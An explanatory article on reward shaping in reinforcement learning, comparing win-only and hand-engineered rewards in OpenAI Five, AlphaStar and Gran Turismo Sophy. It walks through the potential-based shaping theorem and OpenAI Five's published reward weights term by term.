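# Hand-engineered rewards in OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and Gran Turismo Sophy

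## Why the three projects did not reward winning alone

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. For a game, the simplest reward is a point for winning and nothing for losing. Engineers on three large projects instead wrote rewards by hand that also counted things other than the result. OpenAI Five beat the world champions of the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached professional level at StarCraft II the same year, and Sony AI's Gran Turismo Sophy outraced champion players of the driving game Gran Turismo in 2021.

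### The three games

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Small computer-controlled units called creeps stream from each base towards the other, along routes defended by towers. Players collect gold, much of it by killing creeps, and spend it on items that make their heroes stronger. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the other team's base. Gold, kills and destroyed towers help a team do this but don't count towards the result. OpenAI Five played a reduced version of the game, with 17 of its 117 heroes.

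StarCraft II is also a real-time strategy game, played here by two players. Each starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, constructs buildings that unlock new kinds of unit, and raises an army to destroy the opponent's base. Early resources are scarce, so players plan the sequence of their first constructions, called the build order. A poor build order can lose the game long before the armies meet. DeepMind kept a reward based on whether the agent won or lost, and added rewards for playing strategies similar to those in human games.

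Gran Turismo is a racing simulator. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) presents car racing as an extreme case of making real-time decisions in a physical system among humans. Drivers may not gain time by leaving the track or gain places by ramming other cars. Some contact is normal in close racing, however, and stewards, the human judges of a race, decide whether a particular bump deserves a penalty. A reward for finishing first would be the same for a clean pass and a shove if both gained the place. Winning was therefore an incomplete description of what the engineers wanted, regardless of how hard it was to learn.

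### Reward, return and value

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action or, more exactly, into a probability for each available action. In OpenAI Five the policy is a neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers, and five copies of it play the five heroes. Training changes those numbers so as to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

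R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward at the next step, and R₂ is the reward at the step after that. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number slightly below 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ again. The closer γ is to 1, the longer the agent's horizon, which is the stretch of game time over which rewards still matter.

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar also learned a value function, which predicts the future return from the current situation. The learning algorithm makes an action more likely in similar situations if it leads to a higher return than predicted, and less likely if it leads to a lower one.

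A win-only reward, or sparse reward, depends only on the result of the game. A shaped reward, or dense reward, also includes components called shaping terms for intermediate events such as gaining gold or passing a car.

### One result after 20,000 steps

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, which makes roughly 20,000 steps a game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's full account of the project, compares this with chess, which usually lasts 80 moves, and Go, which usually lasts 150. Each of the team's five heroes acts at every step, so together they make about 100,000 choices in a game. If the only reward is for winning, the learning algorithm gets a single number for all of them.

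Credit assignment, the task of working out which earlier actions caused a later reward, is hard here partly because most actions hardly matter. OpenAI (2018) gave the example of ordering a hero to walk somewhere, which usually changes little, whereas a single teleport across the map can alter the course of a game. If the only reward is for winning, good moves in a lost game look bad and blunders in a won game look good, and telling them apart requires averaging over a great many games.

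Discounting also makes it hard to learn from winning alone. In the comparison runs for its reward experiments, OpenAI used a discount factor of 0.9993. Over 20,000 steps that factor compounds to less than one millionth, so at the start of a game the discounted reward for eventually winning is almost zero. At that setting, an agent learns how to play the opening minutes from the shaping terms. For a run that rewarded only winning, OpenAI raised the factor to 0.99996, so that about 45 per cent of the final reward reaches the first step. The return after an early action is then noisier, because it includes the effects of luck and mistakes over the next 45 minutes.

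Self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself, removes one obstacle to learning from wins alone. A beginner who faces a master never wins and so never receives a win-only reward. In self-play the two sides are about equally strong, and every finished game produces a winner to learn from. OpenAI Five learned this way, starting from random settings, and in its first games the heroes wandered aimlessly about the map. It played 80 per cent of its games against its latest version and 20 per cent against older ones. OpenAI chose this mixture to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent settles into habits that work only against itself. Self-play does not solve the problem of working out which actions deserve credit for a win.

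Self-play also makes progress hard to see, because an agent that plays itself wins half its games however good it becomes. OpenAI therefore had its agents play a fixed pool of 83 reference agents and rated them with TrueSkill, a system that computes skill ratings from game results. A rating of 0 corresponds to random play, and a gap of about 8.3 points means the stronger side wins about 80 per cent of the time. A program hand-scripted by OpenAI's engineers, which could beat beginners but not amateurs, rated around 105. The version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions rated 254. Four runs with identical settings ended up about 2 points apart, so a 2-point difference between two experiments means little.

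OpenAI ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one component to measure its effect. In one, Berner and colleagues switched off the shaping terms and rewarded only the result. To their surprise, the agent still learned, reaching a rating of 155 and consistently beating the scripted program. But it needed far more games than the agent with the shaped reward to reach a given level. It learned to coordinate fights towards the end of the game but played the opening less well, as one would expect if credit from the final result reaches the last minutes first. OpenAI had already seen a similar slowdown in 2018 with an agent for one-on-one Dota 2, which took about ten times longer to train on winning alone.

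So a win-only reward was workable in Dota 2, but it slowed training. The size of the slowdown at full scale is unknown, because the ablation was a small run and both of OpenAI's full-size training runs of OpenAI Five used the shaped reward. The main run lasted ten months, so a slowdown of even a few times would have been reason enough to shape the reward.

### When shaping changes the best policy

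A shaped reward is dangerous because an agent can maximise it without doing what its designers intended. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal.

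Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give a small numerical example of the problem. Four positions lie in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Each move between positions costs 1, the final move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting, so the best policy is to go straight to the goal. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move between positions, a step forward followed by a step back gains 1 point instead of losing 2 (middle column of the table). Another round trip then always improves the agent's score, so it never has a reason to finish.

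| | Original reward | Bonus of 3 for each forward move | Potentials 0, 3, 6, 9, and 9 at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| One move back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Final move into the goal | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Straight route from the first position | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Each extra step forward and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |

The last column shows the fix. The designer assigns each position a number, called its potential, and adds to the agent's reward the potential of the position it reaches minus that of the position it left. Moving forward still earns the extra 3, but moving back now loses 3, so the round trip loses 2 points, as it did originally. The straight route totals 106 instead of 97. Every other route's total also rises by 9, the difference in potential between the goal and the starting position, so the best route stays the same.

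Discounting weakens the trap in the middle column but doesn't remove it. In this example, shuttling forever earns more than finishing when the discount factor exceeds about 0.995. OpenAI Five's factor in 2018 started at 0.998. The threshold would differ in another game, but the conflict is general because a horizon long enough for a distant win to count is also long enough for small repeatable bonuses to add up.

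Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned the repair into a theorem. Write s for a state of the game, a for the action the agent takes in it and s′ for the state that follows. A shaping term F is potential-based if there is some function Φ (phi) of the state alone such that

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If F has this form, every policy that is best under the original reward plus F is also best under the original reward, and the other way round. The proof rests on a cancellation. Over three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted shaping rewards are

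[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate terms cancel. As the number of steps grows, the first term on the right shrinks to zero (provided Φ is bounded), leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent began. Single moves may still earn a positive shaping reward, as the forward moves do in the table. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses this point because people sometimes take the theorem to mean that a loop earns no shaping reward at all. The theorem guarantees that no policy can raise its total by looping.

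The converse of the theorem matters more for hand-written rewards. If F does not have this form, there is some game, with its own rules and original reward, in which no policy that is best under the shaped reward is also best under the original one. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates the result in these terms. A bonus without this form may still be harmless in a particular game, but the designer has to find that out by other means.

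The theorem has three qualifications that matter for games like Dota 2. First, a game ends after finitely many steps, so the leftover term does not vanish by itself, and designers usually remove it by setting the potential to zero in every final state. If Klassen's example had followed that convention, the last move would have given a reward of 91 and the straight route 97, as in the original. Second, the theorem covers which policy is best, not how fast an agent finds it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the speed of learning depends on the potential. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the value function of the best policy, which would make learning easy, but a designer who had that function would hardly need to train an agent. Third, the original theorem is about a single agent. Bahrpeyma describes a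 later extension to several agents, under which potential-based shaping preserves the game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

Berner and colleagues write that they modelled OpenAI Five's reward "loosely" on potential-based shaping and that the theorem's guarantees do not apply to it. For example, a hero receives reward for each unit of gold it gains and keeps that reward when it later spends or loses the gold, so gathering more gold yields more shaping reward. Under potential-based shaping with a potential of zero at the end, the discounted total of shaping reward would depend only on the starting state, regardless of how much gold anyone gathered.

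## First attempts in StarCraft II and one-on-one Dota 2, 2017 to mid-2018

DeepMind and OpenAI published their first results on these games within a few days of each other in August 2017. DeepMind tried two rewards in StarCraft II, and its agents won no games with either. OpenAI's bot, which learned from a shaped reward, beat top professionals at a one-on-one version of Dota 2. Over the next ten months, OpenAI found out, partly by accident, how much of that shaping a bot could learn without.

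### StarCraft II: the result against the score

Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) released software that lets learning programs play *StarCraft II*, and used it to compare two rewards. The first, which they called the reward they really cared about, was a win-only reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The second was the change at each step in the agent's Blizzard score, which the game (made by Blizzard) shows players on the final screen. The score adds up the resources a player holds, the upgrades researched, and the units and buildings alive or under construction.

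Mining raises this score and losing units or buildings lowers it. Spending leaves it unchanged, because resources spent on a new building still count toward the total. The score therefore gives an agent feedback throughout the game, and it correlates to some extent with winning. But both players' scores can rise at once, and destroying an enemy building adds nothing to the attacker's score.

Vinyals and colleagues described the score as a shaping reward, but they trained agents on either the score or the result of the game, not on both together. The changes in score over a game add up to the final score minus the starting score, so without discounting an agent would maximise its final score regardless of who won. The theorem on potential-based shaping does not rule this out, because the agents trained on score received no reward for winning.

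The agents played as Terran, one of the game's three factions, on one tournament map. They faced the weakest of the game's ten built-in opponents, which follow hand-written rules. Games still undecided after 30 minutes counted as ties. The agents acted about three times a second, so a 30-minute game took about 5,000 decisions, each from roughly 100 million possible actions. The team tried three neural network designs and ran 100 experiments for each method with randomly chosen training settings. Each run lasted 600 million steps, or about seven years of play.

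With the win-only reward, the most successful agent avoided some losses by moving its Terran buildings, which can fly, out of the opponent's range. A player loses only when all of its buildings are gone, and the built-in opponent struggled to destroy the flying buildings before the time limit. An agent that never wins can increase this reward only by turning losses into ties, which here led it away from fighting.

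Most agents with the score reward kept their first workers mining and built nothing else. This was a poor way to raise even the score, because a player who builds more workers mines faster and a player with an army loses fewer buildings. The difference between the score and winning therefore does not fully explain the behavior.

A more likely explanation is that the agents got stuck at a policy that was better than small variations on it. Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds (2017), in *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, showed an agent early in training that failed to keep its workers mining. An agent can stop that loss immediately by leaving the workers alone. But a new worker raises the score only later, when it brings in minerals, and an army is useful only after a long chain of correct orders.

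The team's mini-games, short tasks on small maps with their own rewards, support this explanation. In CollectMineralsAndGas the agent's reward is the total it collects within a time limit, so the reward and the goal are the same. Even so, only the best agent with one of the three network designs learned to build extra workers and send them to mine. The others kept their starting income, as the agents in the full game had. The table's column for trained agents gives the highest mean score among the three designs.

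| Mini-game | Reward | Random actions | Best trained agent | Novice human tester | Professional-level player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToBeacon | +1 for each beacon reached | 1 | 26 | 26 | 28 |
| DefeatRoaches | +10 per enemy killed, −1 per soldier lost | 1 | 101 | 41 | 215 |
| CollectMineralsAndGas | Resources collected | 12 | 3,978 | 6,880 | 7,566 |
| BuildMarines | Soldiers built | under 1 | 6 | 138 | 133 |

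The agents did well on tasks that rewarded actions within seconds, such as walking to a beacon or fighting, but badly on tasks where they had to use resources first and were rewarded only later. In BuildMarines, an agent has to gather minerals and build two kinds of building before it can produce any soldiers. The best trained agent averaged 6 soldiers, while a method with no learning, which generated random networks and kept the one that scored highest, averaged 8. A dense reward didn't help much if the agent could not stumble on the first rewarded event.

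Vinyals and colleagues concluded that the full game was "completely intractable for off-the-shelf baseline algorithms" with either reward. They then trained a network on 800,000 recorded human games to predict the player's next action. In the full game it produced more soldiers than any of the reinforcement learning agents did in BuildMarines, where the choice of actions was much smaller. The same network learned to predict the winner and was right 64 per cent of the time. They suggested that this prediction could guide an agent long before the game ends, which is the role Klassen gives to the ideal potential. However, the predictor did no better than chance in the first two minutes, when players are choosing their build orders. They recommended that future agents start by imitating human play and then train on the result. AlphaStar later did this, with added rewards for resembling human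 strategies.

The experiment is stronger evidence about the difficulty of the game than about rewards. It used one learning algorithm and little play by later standards, since OpenAI Five was playing 180 years of games a day by June 2018. Instead of using self-play, the agents played a fixed opponent that they never beat, so those with the win-only reward never received the 1 for winning. The failure of the win-only and score agents therefore does not show that either a win-only reward or shaping is useless in StarCraft II.

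### The one-on-one Dota 2 bot

OpenAI made its announcement two days after DeepMind's. In one-on-one Dota 2, each player has a single hero and wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) reported that its bot had beaten Dendi, a former world champion, on stage at The International, the game's main annual tournament. The bot had learned from scratch by self-play, without imitation.

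OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) says the one-on-one bot was rewarded for winning and for "basic metrics like health and last hits". A last hit is the blow that kills a creep, and it earns the player gold. In June 2018 OpenAI added kills to the list. The company published no weights for these terms and wrote in 2017 that it was not ready to discuss the agent's internals.

Unlike DeepMind's score agents, the bot did more than accumulate intermediate rewards. OpenAI estimated that it would reach about 97 of a possible 101 last hits in ten minutes, compared with 70 for the company's hand-scripted bot. OpenAI had to extrapolate the trained bot's figure because it destroyed the tower before the ten minutes were up. A policy that maximised only last hits would have left the tower standing and kept collecting them.

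The bot also learned to give up shaped reward for a later gain. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, described an example in Y Combinator's podcast interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017). Two days before the match with Dendi, the team noticed that the newest version was losing a lot of health at the start of the game, although health was one of its reward terms, and feared a bug. A semi-professional tester ran in to kill the apparently weak bot and lost five times in a row before he worked out how to beat it. The bot had learned to take damage as bait. The reward had no term for baiting, but the tactic worked against the other copies in self-play, which learned to counter it after a few more hours of training. The health term evidently wasn't large enough to stop the bot from sacrificing health for a later advantage.

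The fixes OpenAI described after the bot lost to people changed the games it trained on, not its reward. When a tester was winning consistently, the team varied the heroes' health, speed and other properties more widely during training, and the tester began to lose. A professional later beat the bot by buying an unusual item early, so the team added that purchase to the list the bot drew from in training. Visitors to The International then played more than 1,000 games against the bot and found other ways to beat it, such as luring its creeps into a long chase until its tower fell. OpenAI attributed these losses to situations the bot had never seen.

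### Blocking creeps, with and without a reward for it

OpenAI wrote one reward for a particular manoeuvre, called creep blocking. At the start of a game, skilled players walk in front of the friendly creeps to slow them down, so that the first fight takes place closer to their own tower. This happens before the opponent appears, and OpenAI trained it separately with a "creep block" reward. After one set of matches at The International, the team replaced this part of the bot with an improved version, and the bot's TrueSkill rating rose by one point.

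OpenAI's accounts of how the bot learned creep blocking differ slightly. The 2017 and 2018 posts mention only reinforcement learning. In the podcast, Brockman said that he had first trained a network to copy creep blocking from recordings of expert players. At first the network zigzagged across the lane even when there were no creeps to block. He improved it until it blocked reliably, and a colleague then refined it by reinforcement learning. If that version went into the bot, the claim that the bot used no imitation is wrong for the opening seconds of the game.

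The special reward later turned out to be unnecessary in at least one case. A team member left a model for two-against-two games training while he was on holiday, to see how much it would gain from the extra time, and it learned to block creeps without any reward for doing so. OpenAI listed this among its surprising findings in 2018.

The episode suggests that a reward for one manoeuvre can substitute for longer training. It does not show that the agent could have done without shaping, because OpenAI did not describe the rest of that model's reward. If the reward resembled the one-on-one bot's, terms such as last hits could have taught creep blocking indirectly, since last hits are safer to collect when the fight is near one's own tower. The evidence also comes from a single run, and OpenAI gave neither its length nor a rating for it.

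### The one-on-one bot on winning alone

OpenAI tested shaping more directly by removing the one-on-one bot's rewards for last hits, kills and the like and training it only on whether it won or lost. The run used 4,500 processor cores and 16 K80 graphics processors. The agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, about the level of a semi-professional, compared with 90 for the best one-on-one bot, and trained about ten times more slowly. These ratings apply to the one-on-one game and are not comparable with OpenAI Five's. The agent's rating also levelled off for a while mid-run before rising again, whereas OpenAI's learning curves were usually smooth.

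A rating of 70 is a strong result. The semi-professional who tested the 2017 bot ranked above 99.99 per cent of players. DeepMind's agents had learned almost nothing from a similar reward. One obvious difference is that they did not train by self-play, but one-on-one Dota 2 is also a smaller game than StarCraft II, and OpenAI had far more computing power.

The slowdown is harder to interpret than the rating because OpenAI did not specify whether "slower" refers to games played or hours of training, or which run it used for comparison. The 2017 bot trained on about 60,000 cores and 256 graphics processors, some 13 to 16 times the hardware of the win-only run. If OpenAI was comparing hours with a run of that size, the difference in hardware could explain the entire tenfold slowdown. The gap between 70 and 90 has the same problem, because the two agents differed in hardware as well as reward.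 The plateau is better evidence that the reward itself had an effect, since less hardware should stretch a learning curve rather than change its shape, but it comes from a single run.

OpenAI concluded that "binary rewards can give good performance," but it wrote in the same post that a good reward helps an agent explore. It still gave OpenAI Five a shaped reward, made up mostly of the statistics that human players use to follow their progress.

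The experiment also could not have settled the matter for the full game. The 2017 bot could destroy a tower in under ten minutes with a single hero, while the full game is several times longer and spreads the credit for a win over five heroes. The later five-against-five ablation is better evidence.

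## The OpenAI Five reward, term by term

OpenAI published the weights of OpenAI Five's shaped reward twice, first in June 2018, when the agent had just begun to beat amateur teams, and again in Berner and colleagues' December 2019 paper. The table below gives the final version from that paper in full. All five heroes receive each team reward, while only the hero responsible receives a solo reward.

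| Term | Weight | Goes to | What earns or costs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience gained | 0.002 | Solo | Each point of experience, which raises a hero's level |
| Gold gained | 0.006 | Solo | Each unit of gold |
| Gold spent | 0.0006 | Solo | Each unit spent on items without using the courier, the unit that carries items to heroes |
| Last hit | −0.16 | Solo | Landing the blow that kills an enemy creep |
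| Deny | 0.15 | Solo | Killing a friendly creep before the enemy can |
| Killed hero | −0.6 | Solo | Killing an enemy hero |
| Hero death | −1 | Solo | Dying |
| Courier death | −2 | Team | Losing the team's courier |
| Health changed | 2 | Solo | Change in health, as a fraction of the hero's maximum, on a curved scale |
| Mana changed | 0.75 | Solo | Change in mana, the energy that abilities use up, as a fraction of the maximum |
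| Tier 1 tower | 2.25 | Team | Destroying an outermost tower |
| Tier 2 tower | 3 | Team | Destroying the next tower in |
| Tier 3 tower | 4.5 | Team | Destroying a tower at the edge of the base |
| Tier 4 tower | 2.25 | Team | Destroying a tower beside the ancient |
| Shrine | 2.25 | Team | Destroying a shrine, a building that heals heroes |
| Barracks | 6 | Team | Destroying a barracks, which strengthens the attackers' creeps |
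| Megas unlocked | 4 | Team | Destroying the last barracks, which makes those creeps stronger still |
| Gained Aegis | 5 | Team | Taking the Aegis, an item that revives a hero who dies |
| Ancient's health | 5 | Team | Change in the ancient's health, as a fraction of its maximum |
| Win | 5 | Team | Winning the game |
| Lane assignment | −0.15 | Solo | Each second in the wrong lane |

Only the ratios between these numbers matter much, because the training program divided rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation. A unit of gold is worth 0.006, so at the start of a game a tier 1 tower is worth as much to each hero as 375 gold, a barracks as much as 1,000 and the win term as much as 833. A rule explained below changes these values as the game goes on.

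### Gold, experience and kills

The terms for gaining gold and experience apply throughout the game, and a hero earns gold and experience from both creeps and enemy heroes. Several of the other solo terms correct the reward that these two terms already give.

The reward includes a surprising −0.6 for killing an enemy hero. A kill also brings gold and experience, and Berner and colleagues explain that the reward for these is already very high, so the negative term reduces the total. OpenAI said in June 2018 that the total was still positive. The reward for the gold alone outweighs the deduction if a kill brings in more than 100. For example, a hero who gains 300 gold and 200 experience from a kill receives 1.8 for the gold and 0.4 for the experience, loses 0.6, and ends up with 1.6.

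The −0.16 for a last hit also offsets part of the reward for the gold and experience it brings. Berner and colleagues give a net reward of about 0.4, which implies that the gold and experience from a typical creep are worth about 0.56. A deny helps a team mainly by keeping gold from its opponents, and the hero gets a small bonus for it.

In 2018, OpenAI named net worth, kills, deaths, assists and last hits as the player statistics on which it based the reward. The actual terms match that list only loosely. For example, neither version has a term for assists, and the explicit term for kills is negative in both.

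### Health and mana

The health term does not treat all health alike. If x is the fraction of full health a hero has left, its value is

v(x) = (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2,

and the hero's reward is 2 times the change in v. The formula gives 0 for a dead hero and 1 for a healthy one, but it climbs quickly at first and then flattens out.

| Health left | Value v | Reward lost in falling from full health to this level |
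|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 25% | 0.47 | 1.07 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 1.56 |
| 0% | 0 | 2 |

Losing the first quarter of a hero's health reduces the reward by 0.25, and losing the last quarter reduces it by 0.93. The slope of the curve is 2.5 at zero health and 0.5 at full health, so a small loss of health near death reduces the reward five times as much as the same loss near full health. OpenAI did not tune this function after choosing it.

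The steep part of the curve gives the agent an incentive to protect a weak hero, but it did not make the agent timid. Berner and colleagues observed that human players tend to be cautious when their hero is low on health, whereas OpenAI Five seemed to judge well when an attack with a weak hero was worth the risk. Healing restores most of the reward lost in such an attack if the hero survives. If the hero dies, it permanently loses a further 1.

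The reward for mana is linear. A hero that spends a fifth of its mana on an ability loses 0.15 reward, which it regains as its mana regenerates. The term therefore mildly discourages casting a spell unless its effects make up for the loss.

### Buildings and the win

A team earns two-thirds of the reward for a tower, shrine or barracks gradually as the building loses health, and the last third in a lump sum when it falls. A tier 1 tower thus brings 1.5 for the damage and 0.75 for its destruction. The team still earns some reward for an attack that fails halfway, which helps an agent that has not yet learned to destroy a building.

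The reward table has two entries for winning. Taking the ancient from full health to zero is worth 5, and the win itself is worth another 5, so destroying an undamaged ancient earns each hero 10 before any weighting. The table has no entry for losing, but the losing team is still penalized because the other team's reward is subtracted from its own.

### Subtracting the other team's average

Dota 2 is a zero-sum game, so whatever helps one team hurts the other. Gold and experience are not zero-sum, since both teams can collect them at the same time. Two copies of an agent in self-play could both earn a large reward by leaving each other alone and killing creeps. The Blizzard score in StarCraft II had the same weakness.

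OpenAI removed this possibility by subtracting from each hero's reward the average reward of the five enemy heroes. Call the teams A and B, and write Ā and B̄ for the average rewards of their heroes before the subtraction. The five heroes of A had 5Ā in total and each of them gives up B̄, which leaves 5Ā − 5B̄. The heroes of B are left with 5B̄ − 5Ā. The ten rewards therefore add up to

(5Ā − 5B̄) + (5B̄ − 5Ā) = 0.

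In the kill described above, the killer earned 1.6, so its team averaged 0.32. If the victim began the fight at full health and the killer did all the damage, the victim lost 2 for its health and 1 for dying, so its team averaged −0.6.

| Hero | Before subtraction | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Killer | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Each of the killer's four teammates | 0 | 0.6 |
| Victim | −3 | −3.32 |
| Each of the victim's four teammates | 0 | −0.32 |

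The last column adds up to zero. In this example, the killer gains 0.6 from the victim's losses and loses 0.6 through the explicit kill term, although OpenAI did not give this as the reason for the term's value.

The subtraction also rewards defence. When one team destroys a tower, every hero on the other team loses 2.25, so an agent that saves a tower avoids a loss even though the table has no term for defending. Similarly, the 5 for a win becomes −5 for each hero on the losing team. Team spirit, which sets how much teammates share their rewards, only redistributes reward within a team, so the two teams' rewards still sum to zero.

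The subtraction makes the reward zero-sum, but an agent still maximises its team's lead in gold, health, buildings and the rest. This differs from a reward for winning, because a team can lead in gold and lose the game.

### Weighting by game time

Berner and colleagues note that heroes become so much more powerful during a game that one who struggled to kill a single weak creep early on can often kill many with one stroke later. Late play therefore generates much more reward, positive and negative, than early play. Without a correction, training would focus on the end of the game at the expense of the opening.

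OpenAI's correction was to multiply rewards by

0.6^(T / 10 minutes),

where T is the time since the game began. The factor is 1 at the start, 0.6 after ten minutes and 0.216 after thirty, and it halves about every 13.6 minutes. A hero that gains 100 gold earns 0.6 in the first seconds of a game and 0.13 at the half-hour mark.

The weighting resembles discounting. At 7.5 steps a second, ten minutes is 4,500 steps, so each step of delay multiplies a reward by a further 0.6^(1/4500), or about 0.9999. If every reward carried the weighting, the best policy would be the same as for unweighted rewards with a slightly lower discount factor, because from any given moment the weighting scales all future rewards by the same number and then discounts them a little more. Its main effect would be on learning, where it keeps late-game rewards from outweighing early ones.

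In the 2019 version, however, Berner and colleagues applied the weighting to every reward except the one for winning or losing.

### How the weights changed after June 2018

The June 2018 version had 18 weights, and 13 of them match the final table. These are the weights for experience, gold gained, health, mana, kills, deaths, shrines, barracks, the four tiers of tower and the last barracks. The building weights look different at first, because in June OpenAI expressed them through a formula. A team received a score for each of its standing buildings equal to

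weight × (1 + 2 × fraction of health left),

and its reward was the change in that score. A tier 1 tower had a weight of 0.75, so an intact one was worth 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. Its owners lost 1.5 of this as the tower lost its health and the other 0.75 when it fell, and the subtraction rule gave the attackers the same amounts with the sign reversed. Multiplying by 3 turns all the other June weights for towers, shrines and barracks into the ones in the final table.

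The remaining differences are these:

| Item | June 2018 | December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient, from intact to destroyed | 7.5 | 5 |
| Win | 2.5 | 5 |
| Last hit | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| Deny | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Wrong lane | −0.02 (no unit of time given) | −0.15 a second |
| Courier death | none | −2 |
| Gold spent | none | 0.0006 |
| Gained Aegis | none | 5 |
| Game-time weighting | All rewards | All rewards except the win |

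The lane penalty probably did not change. Heroes in training games had to stay in certain lanes for a while, which was meant to make the agent explore. The June figure of 0.02 is most likely per step and the later figure of 0.15 per second, since OpenAI Five acted 7.5 times a second and 0.02 × 7.5 = 0.15.

The change for last hits is harder to dismiss. In June 2018 OpenAI described the weight of +0.16 as a supplement to the reward for the gold and experience from a last hit, and in 2019 Berner and colleagues described the weight of −0.16 as a reduction of that reward. Each description matches its sign, so a simple misprint is unlikely. OpenAI may have reversed the weight, or one of the descriptions may be wrong about the code.

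Two of the new terms, for courier deaths and the Aegis, cover events that could not happen in the version of the game OpenAI Five played in June. Each team then had five couriers that could not die. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that a single mortal courier replaced them for the tournament that August, after only six days of training with the new rule. The Aegis comes from Roshan, a powerful neutral creature, and OpenAI announced in July that it had added him to the game. These changes don't explain the small reward for spending gold without the courier.

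The total for destroying an undamaged ancient was 10 in both versions. In June this was 5 for its health, 2.5 for its fall and a bonus of 2.5 for winning. The later version appears to merge the last two into a single win term of 5. But the weighting by game time makes the totals differ. At 30 minutes the factor is 0.216. The June rule applies it to the whole reward, which gives 10 × 0.216, or about 2.2. The later rule applies it only to the ancient's health, which gives 5 + 5 × 0.216, or about 6.1. These figures and the others in the table below are calculated from the published weights and assume that the ancient loses all its health at about the time shown.

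| Time of the win | Weighting factor | June 2018 rule | December 2019 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.6 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 20 minutes | 0.36 | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| 30 minutes | 0.216 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| 45 minutes | 0.10 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

Exempting the win from the weighting matters most when the agent has to choose between winning and earning some other reward. Under the June rule, the weighting shrank all rewards equally, so destroying the ancient was always worth as much as 1,667 gold for each hero. Under the later rule, it was worth as much as about 4,700 gold at 30 minutes, and more after that. The longer a game lasted, the closer the later reward came to rewarding winning alone.

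Neither OpenAI nor Berner and colleagues gave a date or reason for this change. The code may not have changed, since the June description was brief and could have left out an exception that already existed.

### Which terms resemble potential-based shaping

Some terms come much closer to potential-based shaping than others, and health is one of the closest. A hero that loses health and heals again gets back the reward it lost, much as the last column of Klassen's example cancels a step forward and a step back. With Φ = 2v(x) as the potential, the hero's reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The theorem requires γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with the discount factor included. The difference between the two is easy to isolate:

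Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets is potential-based and harmless. The last part is a small extra reward at every step for being healthy. With a discount factor of 0.9993 and full health, it comes to 0.0014 a step, or about 0.01 a second, which is less than the reward for 2 gold. The mana term has the same structure and a smaller weight. The game-time weighting adds another small distortion, because a hero that loses health early and heals late gets back slightly less reward than it lost.

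Buildings also come close, because the reward for damaging them follows their state. But the term left over at the end of a game is harmless only if the potential is zero in the final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two final states, with an original reward of 0 for entering the first and 100 for entering the second. If the designer gives them potentials of 1,000 and 10, and the state before them a potential of 0, entering the first earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ. The agent then prefers the first state, despite its lower original reward, whenever γ is greater than about 0.1.

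OpenAI did not reset the value of buildings to zero at the end of a game. A team keeps its reward for every enemy building it has destroyed, so a win earns more if the team has also destroyed the enemy's barracks. For example, a team might be one blow away from destroying the ancient at 30 minutes, with a discount factor of 0.9993. The blow is worth 5 under the 2019 rule, and a barracks is worth 6 × 0.216, or 1.3. If the win is certain either way, destroying the barracks first increases the return as long as the detour takes less than about 40 seconds. Under the June rule, the final blow would have been worth only 1.1, and a detour of up to about two minutes would have increased the return. These figures follow from the weights, not from any reported behavior of OpenAI Five, but they show one practical benefit of exempting the win from the weighting.

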